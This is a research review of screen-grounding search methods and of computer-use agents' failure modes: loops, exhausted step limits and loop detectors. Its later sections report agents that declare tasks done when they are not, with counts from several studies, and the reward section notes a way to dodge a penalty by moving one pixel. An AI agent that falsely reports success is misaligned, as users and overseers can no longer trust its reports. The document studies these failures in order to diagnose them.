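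GUI-Cursor searches the same way the untrained models did, starting with the cursor in the middle of the screenshot. At each step, the model writes a short analysis, then either gives a new position or stops. It keeps the earlier images and answers throughout the search.

#### Rewards and penalties

During training, the model makes 12 attempts at each instruction, with up to four moves per attempt. The training method compares the attempts and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the cursor ends outside the target, the position reward is

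1 − distance to the target

with distances measured as fractions of the screen's width and height. Inside the target, the reward is between 1 and 2 and is highest at the centre. The system then subtracts 0.2 for each of four faults:

- stopping outside the target
- reaching the target but ending outside it
- ending farther from the target than the first guess
- predicting the same position more than once

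The next table applies these rules to a target that is 0.1 away from a distractor. It leaves out a small separate reward for using the right output format.

| Search | Position reward | Faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the centre of the target | 2.0 | None | 2.0 |
| Stops on the distractor after one move | 0.9 | False stop | 0.7 |
| Repeats the distractor until it runs out of moves | 0.9 | Repeated position | 0.7 |
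| Repeats the distractor, then stops | 0.9 | Repeated position, false stop | 0.5 |
| Starts on the target, moves to the distractor and stops | 0.9 | Leaving the target, moving away, false stop | 0.3 |

A model earns the same reward whether it loops on a distractor or stops there at once, so the penalties don't teach it which is worse. Both earn much less than finding the target. The penalty for repeated positions also applies only to identical coordinates, so a model can avoid it by moving one pixel on the same wrong icon.

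#### What happened without each penalty

Zhao and colleagues also trained versions of the model with individual penalties removed, and counted the tasks in which the model moved the cursor more than once after the first crop.

| Version | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All penalties | 0.5% | 9.4% |
| Without the repeated-position penalty | 1.3% | 16.6% |
| Without the false-stop penalty | 0.0% | 0.1% |

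Without the penalty for repeated positions, the agent made several moves on about 114 more ScreenSpot-Pro tasks, and its accuracy was lower. Late in training, the number of moves rose sharply and training became unstable. This is close to direct evidence that the penalty reduces useless searching, but the table counts moves rather than returns to the same position, so some of the extra moves may have gone to new places.

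Without the penalty for false stops, the model almost always made only one move. Stopping immediately is a simple way to avoid repeating a position. Penalising loops but not premature stops may therefore produce a model that hardly searches.

Training didn't eliminate repetition. In one example, the instruction was to turn off the synthesis of a file in Vivado, a program for designing electronic circuits. GUI-Cursor reached the right checkbox but then kept predicting the same position. Its written analysis kept describing the checkbox as still ticked, apparently because it was waiting for a click that the test didn't carry out. Repeated coordinates can therefore come from a search that has found its target but doesn't stop.

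In another example, the instruction was to edit class settings, and one of the model's guesses landed on a neighbouring button, "Class Defaults". With the cursor visible there, the model identified the mistake and moved to the right button. Seeing the last click helps only if the model can tell that the click is wrong, and in a third case it did not. It stopped on the wrong icon after a single move and described the icon as correctly identified.

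The cursor measures 20 by 31 pixels, so it can also cover a small icon completely. GUI-Cursor keeps the earlier images partly for this reason, and in one example it used them to confirm a target that the cursor had partly hidden.

#### How much the extra moves helped

The version of GUI-Cursor built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 93.9% on ScreenSpot-V2, so training removed the untrained model's large loss. The trained model reached 93.2% with one step, so most of its score didn't depend on searching.

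| Maximum steps | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 56.0% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 56.5% | 0.89 |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Cursor's second step raised accuracy by 10.7 points. That step uses a crop around the first guess, so the gain may come from the closer view as much as from the cursor. Allowing two more steps added 0.5 points, or about eight tasks. Revising its answer several times therefore made little difference to GUI-Cursor's final accuracy, although learning to revise may have improved its first guesses.

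Zhao and colleagues also tested it in a full agent on OSWorld, with OpenAI's o3 as the planner. The agent completed 57.1% of tasks with a limit of 50 steps. With the same planning strategy but GTA1-7B as the grounding model, the success rate was 53.1% with a limit of 100 steps. The difference is about 15 of 369 tasks, so chance could explain some or all of it. The two grounding models also had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

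On OSWorld-G, which tests grounding alone, however, GTA1-7B scored higher than this version of GUI-Cursor, with 67.7% against 58.0%. GUI-Cursor also failed to refuse any of the benchmark's impossible instructions. Its reward design is based on the assumption that every instruction has a target, so it was never rewarded in training for reporting a missing one.

### Searching inside one model pass

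InnerZoom and ReLaViS avoid the loop of separate crops and predictions. Both keep information about likely regions inside the model and use it before producing a click. They can't return the same coordinates round after round, but they can still settle on the wrong region internally.

#### Keeping evidence that the model already has

InnerZoom is based on a finding about Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes a screenshot through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. In *One Forward Beats Two*, Liu and colleagues checked whether the areas that responded most strongly to the instruction at each layer covered the target. Averaged over four benchmarks, the single strongest area covered the target in up to 69.0% of cases in the middle layers, but in only 14.0% at the last layer.

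On ScreenSpot-Pro, at least one of the five strongest areas covered the target in 93.5% of tasks, but the model clicked correctly in only 53.1%. Accepting any of five areas is a lenient test, but the model still had evidence for the right area in many of the tasks where it clicked in the wrong place.

To test whether this evidence affects the answer, the researchers strengthened the model's attention to parts of the image in the selected areas. Accuracy rose by up to 2.2 points, and in one example the click moved from a nearby distractor to the target. Strengthening attention to the same number of randomly chosen parts helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy by up to 1.1 points. The gain from the selected areas is much smaller than the gap between 93.5% and 53.1%, so stronger attention alone recovers only a few of the missed targets.

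InnerZoom stores detailed visual features from the likely target area, updates them over the later layers and makes them available while the model writes its coordinates. A 4-billion-parameter version was on average 5.3 points more accurate than the same model given the same kind of training without this mechanism. But if the middle layers favour a distractor, InnerZoom would presumably preserve the evidence for the distractor. The experiments measured accuracy and speed but did not measure how often this happened.

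#### Training a search not to commit too early

ReLaViS assigns a probability to each part of the screenshot at each of its four internal steps. It averages the screenshot's visual features, weighted by these probabilities, and feeds the result into the next step. The probabilities from the last step determine the click.

To teach it to narrow its focus gradually, Wu and colleagues repeatedly split the elements in each training screenshot into two compact groups and kept the group that contained the target. This produced a path from the whole screen to a single element. At each stage, the training penalises the model if any remaining element gets less than an equal share of the probability:

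Penalty = Σ max(1/n − m, 0)

Here n is the number of remaining elements, and m is the probability the model assigns to each. If four elements remain and the model puts 85% on a distractor and 5% on each of the other three, those three each fall 20 points short of an equal share of 25%, so the penalty is 0.6. If all four have 25%, the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore favors spreading probability across several elements until the last step, which could reduce the chance of locking onto a distractor early.

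In the final stage of training, each step builds on the model's own earlier predictions instead of the correct ones. This exposes the model to its own errors, which matters because it won't have the correct path when it is in use.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, ReLaViS scored 56.3%, compared with 53.2% for a version with a single search step and otherwise matched training, and it needed only 3.5% more computation. The average gain over five benchmarks was 2.8 points, but on ScreenSpot-V2 it was just 0.3. The penalty applies only in training, and nothing forces the model to keep considering several regions afterwards. In the watercolour brush failure described earlier, the model narrowed its search to the right toolbar and then chose the wrong control. Wu and colleagues report accuracy and show a few individual searches, but they don't report how often the model commits early to a wrong region.

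### Gains on the same model and benchmark

Several of these systems start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so we can compare their results on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| System | Training examples added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | None | 26.8% |
| RegionFocus | None | 33.5% |
| AutoFocus | None | 35.4% |
| DRS-GUI | None | 40.9% |
| ReLaViS | 100,000 | 56.3% |
| GUI-Cursor | 8,000 | 56.5% |

Of the three systems that don't retrain the grounding model, DRS-GUI gained the most, and it is the only one that chooses its region entirely with evidence from other programs. This is consistent with the idea that a second source of evidence helps. But DRS-GUI differs from the other two in many ways, and some of its gain may come from OmniParser V2's training in recognising interface elements.

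The two trained systems scored much higher, mostly for reasons other than the search. The single-step version of ReLaViS scored 53.2%, and GUI-Cursor scored 45.3% with its first guess alone. The changes to the search added at most 3.1 points in ReLaViS and 11.2 points in GUI-Cursor.

RegionFocus and AutoFocus were both tested on three other base models. AutoFocus scored higher on all four, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. With the two UI-TARS models, AutoFocus also had the advantage of using a different model as its checker, while RegionFocus relied on the agent to judge its own clicks.

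When Zhao and colleagues ran RegionFocus with its published code, it took 5.7 seconds per task, more than six times as long as GUI-Cursor. It scored 32.1%, slightly below the published 33.5%.

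## Observations of agents carrying out whole tasks

When a search returns a wrong point, the agent clicks it, receives a new screenshot and carries on. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 count repeated actions, exhausted step limits and false reports of success in recordings of whole tasks. Some of the weaker agents loop often, while the stronger ones, when they fail, usually report success on a task they haven't finished. None of these studies counts how often a visual search fixated on a wrong region.

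### From a wrong click to a failed task

Suppose a user wants to hide the "Shadow" layer in an image editor, and the grounding model picks a point in the row above. If that point doesn't respond to clicks, the screen stays the same. The planner may then repeat its instruction and get the same point, unless it rewords the instruction or tries the menu.

If the spot is the eye icon of the "Background" layer, the click hides the background. Unless the agent notices that it has hidden the wrong layer, it will continue from a state the user never wanted. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* calls this silent semantic drift, because each later action looks reasonable although the run has already departed from the user's goal. A loop detector won't catch it because there is no repetition.

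*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, with a limit of 50 steps. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6, working from screenshots alone, had to order food and then post in a work chat. It reached the checkout, spent its remaining steps trying to toggle a small payment-confirmation control, and never opened the chat. When the same model also received a text list of the elements on the screen, it finished the task in 22 steps.

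### How failed runs end

A failed run can end at the step limit, with an admission of failure or with a false report of success. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, counted all three outcomes on 361 OSWorld tasks for their own agent, built on Qwen3.7-plus, and for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) reports similar counts, averaged over repeated runs, for small models that can run on local hardware, also on 361 OSWorld tasks.

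| Agent | Step limit | Failed tasks | Runs that reached the limit | False reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-plus | 100 | 71 | 6 | 64 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100 | 248 | 147 | 118 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 50 | about 234 | 135 | 97 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 100 | about 267 | 19 | 241 |

The count of six covers only failed runs, while UI-TARS's count of 147 includes 15 runs that still produced the right result. A run can be counted in both of the last two columns.

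Kumar and colleagues conclude that when they fail, weak agents keep going until they reach the limit, while strong agents stop early and report success. But OpenCUA-7B, the weakest agent in the table, ended about 90% of its failures with a false report of success. How an agent fails therefore depends on more than its ability, and its training probably matters too.

*VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks every report of success against visible evidence before accepting it. Most of the agent's failures still ended in a false report of success: 91 of 99 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, and 100 of 116 with Gemini 3 Flash. Without the check, there were 105 and 102 false reports, respectively, so the check prevented only a few.

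A higher step limit doesn't solve the problem either. Lee and Choi tried limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps and gave the models up to four earlier screenshots. With higher limits, fewer runs ran out of steps, but many ended in false reports of success instead. In Kumar and colleagues' runs, reports of success became less reliable as runs grew longer, falling from 88% correct within ten steps to 41% after more than 50.

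#### Why agents rarely report failure

The Qwen3.7-plus agent had a tool for reporting failure and never used it in about 9,100 model calls. Its instructions may be partly responsible, because they reserved the tool for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question an earlier check of whether the task was possible. That check wrongly classified seven impossible tasks as possible. In four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then deferred to the check.

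Kumar and colleagues count 142 runs in which UI-TARS reported failure, which would make the weaker agent much more likely to report its own failures. But it also reported success in 214 runs, correctly or not, so only five of the 361 runs have neither report. Since 147 runs reached the step limit, at least 142 of those must also have a report of success or failure. The simplest explanation is that the software recorded a failure automatically when the steps ran out, in which case most of the failure reports didn't come from the model.

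Jang and colleagues sorted 422 failures from five leading models into three groups. All five models had the text list of elements. The agent used all 50 steps in 51% of the failures, stopped early with much of the task undone in 26%, and stopped early with the task largely complete in 23%. The paper calls the second group "giving up", but an agent in that group may have reported success. The groups are based on the number of steps and the partial-progress score, not on what the agent reported.

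### How often agents loop

An agent can reach the step limit without looping. In one of Jang and colleagues' examples, Opus 4.6 gathered information from three apps and ran out of steps while entering it in a spreadsheet. On tasks that required it to infer the user's habits, its success rate rose from 17% at step 30 to 54% at step 50, which means that many of the runs that went past step 30 were still making progress.

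*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a loop as a group of steps that repeats the previous group without observable progress. Repetition is easy to detect, but deciding whether the agent made progress takes judgement. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of web agents, six experts judged this by reviewing the screenshots, actions and reasoning in each run. Other researchers use simpler rules, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

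Lee and Choi counted steps that exactly repeated the previous action. These made up 32% of steps for Qwen3-VL-8B, 30% for the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 7% for OpenCUA-7B. The counts include useful repetition, such as scrolling down a long page.

Han and colleagues turned off their agent's loop detector and measured how often it looped. Loops appeared in 12.1% of failed tasks with Sonnet 4.6 and 20.7% with Gemini 3 Flash, but made up only 3.2% and 4.9% of all steps. Loops occurred in more runs than the failures can account for, so the agent sometimes looped and still completed the task.

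Kumar and colleagues manually reviewed the six failed runs that reached the limit and found loops in four. In three, the agent reopened the same pivot-table wizard about every 15 steps while switching between menus, macros and scripts. In the fourth, it retyped the same piece of code five times. Loops therefore occurred in at least four of the 71 failures, and there may be more because an agent can also loop before falsely reporting success. In one run that ended with such a report, the agent wrote that it might be "toggling the same checkboxes repeatedly" and then declared the task done after 98 steps.

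Jang and colleagues separately analysed 119 failures by Qwen3.5, a weaker model, and flagged loops in about half of them. They defined a loop as at least three identical actions in a row, and one run contained 38 identical swipes. They didn't apply this rule to the five leading models because it also flagged harmless scrolling and separate taps that landed close together.

### Loops that begin in vision or in planning

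Some loops clearly come from planning errors. One of Lee and Choi's agents kept pressing Ctrl+V with an empty clipboard, and another kept pressing Enter on a licence screen. Neither action requires finding a target. The agent that retyped its code five times probably had a planning problem too. The cause of the pivot-table loops is less clear. The agent could evidently find the wizard, but a missed click inside it might have sent the agent back to the start.

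The iPhone checkout is the best candidate for a loop that began with a visual error, since the same model succeeded once it had the text list. But the list gives each control's current value as well as its position, so the agent working from screenshots may have hit the control and failed to recognise that it was already on. Agents given the list can also open apps directly. With the list, Opus 4.6 completed 26 tasks that it had failed from screenshots, and about 70% of those failures involved trouble with the home screen or switching apps.

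To test the role of planning, Kumar and colleagues replaced the planner in their agent with Claude Opus 5 and kept the same model for looking at the screen and clicking. The new combination succeeded on 23 of 70 tasks that the original agent had failed. They estimate that chance differences between runs could explain about 13 of these successes. The rest suggest that better planning can fix some failures without better vision, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining failures were visual.

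A much larger set of hand-labelled runs leaves the same question open. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 runs on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. About 57% of the runs failed, and the annotators found reasoning or planning errors in 86% of the failures. However, under their scheme, every loop is a planning error and wrong coordinates are an action error. An agent that clicked the same wrong icon ten times would therefore be labelled as having a planning error, even if only its vision was at fault.

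The agents studied by Kumar and colleagues and by Lee and Choi also predict coordinates directly from the screenshot, without a series of crops. They loop between task steps, so even a purely visual loop would differ from the fixation in MEGA-GUI, which happens within a single step.

When an agent has a separate planner and grounding model, researchers can already tell from its records whether a loop began in vision or in planning. It began in vision if the planner named the right element each time but the click missed it, and in planning if the click landed on the named element each time but the task made no progress. To count cases of fixation, researchers would also need the crop and predicted point from every round of search in the loop.

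### How loop detectors work

Most loop detectors compare recent actions, recent screenshots or both. Lee and Choi's detector checks the last five actions before the agent carries out the next one. It flags a proposed click if at least two earlier clicks of the same type landed within 80 pixels of it. Typed text and key presses must match exactly, while repeated scrolling or waiting counts regardless of position. The detector also looks for repeating cycles of two to four actions. After a flag, the system prompts the agent's own model to judge whether the agent is stuck, and intervenes only if the answer is yes.

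In the earlier example, the user wants to hide the "Shadow" layer. The agent keeps aiming at the eye icon in the row above, but its coordinates shift slightly each time.

| Proposed click | Coordinates | Clicks with identical coordinates | Clicks within 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (724, 412) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (727, 410) | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | (722, 413) | 1 | 3 |

A detector that requires three identical clicks never triggers, but one with a tolerance of 80 pixels flags the third proposal before the agent clicks.

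Rounding coordinates is a less reliable way to detect repeated clicks than measuring the distance between them. Kumar and colleagues' monitoring software compares clicks by dividing each coordinate by 50 and rounding the result, which turns the horizontal positions 724, 727 and 722 into 14, 15 and 14. A rule that needs three matching clicks in a row would also miss this loop, because the second click is just past 725, where the rounded value changes from 14 to 15.

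A large tolerance can also block the correct click. If the rows are 40 pixels high, the correct eye icon is at about (724, 452). Once Lee and Choi's system confirms a loop, it rejects any alternative click of the same type within 80 pixels of the repeated one, including a click on the correct icon. If no other valid action remains, the system carries out the original wrong click.

Lee and Choi varied the tolerance with Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 32.8% without their system.

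| Tolerance | Accuracy on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 36.9% |
| 40 pixels | 35.0% |
| 80 pixels | 34.8% |
| 120 pixels | 35.0% |

Exact matching did best, as we would expect if a wide tolerance blocked good clicks. But most settings had only three trials, and Lee and Choi think the differences may be random. Accuracy fell to 33.0% when the detector triggered after two similar actions instead of three, probably because it interrupted useful repetition.

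#### Unchanged screens and retry caps

Han and colleagues' detector also uses screenshots and has three levels. If the same action produces no visible change twice, the agent must switch to another kind of input, such as a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times, the agent must change its strategy. At the third level, a model reviews the recent steps and decides whether the agent should continue or switch.

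Comparing whole screens can catch clicks whose coordinates drift, as long as the screen doesn't change. It can't catch the loop in the example, where the first click on the eye icon hides the background, the second restores it and the third hides it again. Every click changes the screen, so the same screen never appears three times in a row, and only the third level could detect the loop.

Some systems limit retries. The prompt for a GUI-testing agent in *Coding with Eyes* (2026) forbids a third attempt after two identical actions leave the screenshot unchanged. The agent must stop and report a bug. This is sensible if the clicks landed on the right button, but if the grounding model missed it both times, the agent will report a bug in working software.

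Kumar and colleagues tried a statistical rule that detected repeated sequences of three actions in long runs with few new actions. Its results matched their manual review in 12 of 15 runs. It wrongly flagged an agent that was formatting table cells one by one, and it missed loops in which the agent rotated through different wrong approaches. They conclude that a reliable detector needs evidence of progress, such as a change in a file.

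### What happens after a detector responds

An agent can stay stuck in a loop even after the loop has been detected. Lee and Choi gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B a written warning that described the loop and suggested a change of direction. The model still repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time, and 92.8% of the attempted recoveries failed.

Lee and Choi's system instead samples four possible actions, removes those that match the loop and lets the model choose from the rest. All four samples differed from one another in 47.7% of cases and were identical in 8.4%. This seems more encouraging than the example in *BAMI*, where repeated samples on one image almost completely overlapped. But all four samples were the same type of action in 84% of cases, and Lee and Choi counted two clicks as different if their coordinates differed at all, so some of the varied samples may have been clicks a few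 pixels apart on the same wrong icon.

With this change and a stricter test for ending a task, the model's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 38.8%. The number of runs that reached the limit fell from 135 to 117, but false reports of success rose from 97 to 105, so escaping a loop didn't always lead to the goal.

The stricter test had a clearer effect on OpenCUA-7B, which tends to stop too soon. Under this test, the agent may end a task only if every sampled action marks it as done. False reports of success fell from 241 to 172, and runs that reached the limit rose from 19 to 65. Accuracy rose by 4.5 points, or about 16 tasks. Most of the runs that no longer ended in a false report still failed.

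Loop detection also helps some models more than others. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of 50 steps, Han and colleagues' agent scored 63.1% with the detector and 58.9% without it. At 100 steps the difference shrank to 1.8 points, presumably because wasted steps matter less when the limit is higher. Sonnet 4.6 looped less often, and removing the detector at 100 steps changed its score by only 0.04 points.

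### What the scores of leading models show

Kumar and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0 and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4 on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard of 18 August 2026. The human reference score is 72.4. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, so at least one leading model no longer needs a zoom tool to find most small targets.

Anthropic's score of 72.1% for Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld came from a method that crops the screen to locate targets, according to Han and colleagues. A basic version of their own agent scored 69.2% with the same model and a separate grounding model. The two setups also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the value of cropping.

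A high OSWorld score can also come from improvements unrelated to vision. Qwen3.7-plus scored 73.3 in its developer's own setup and 82.9 in Kumar and colleagues' agent, even though that agent shrinks every screenshot to 1280 × 720 pixels and never shows the model the full resolution. The agent checks whether each task is possible and makes a plan. It can also run code, which sometimes lets it avoid the interface. For example, an agent that edits a spreadsheet with a script doesn't need to find the right cell on the screen.

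It is also hard to tell from these scores how the remaining failures happen. The OSWorld score includes partial credit, so 86.0 doesn't mean that exactly 14% of tasks failed. ScreenSpot-Pro allows one answer per target, so it doesn't test what a model does after a miss. If errors were independent, an agent with GPT-6 Astra's miss rate of 7.3% would have a 22% chance of making 20 clicks in a row without a miss. Ordinary screens are easier, but an agent on a long task will still need to recover from some wrong clicks.
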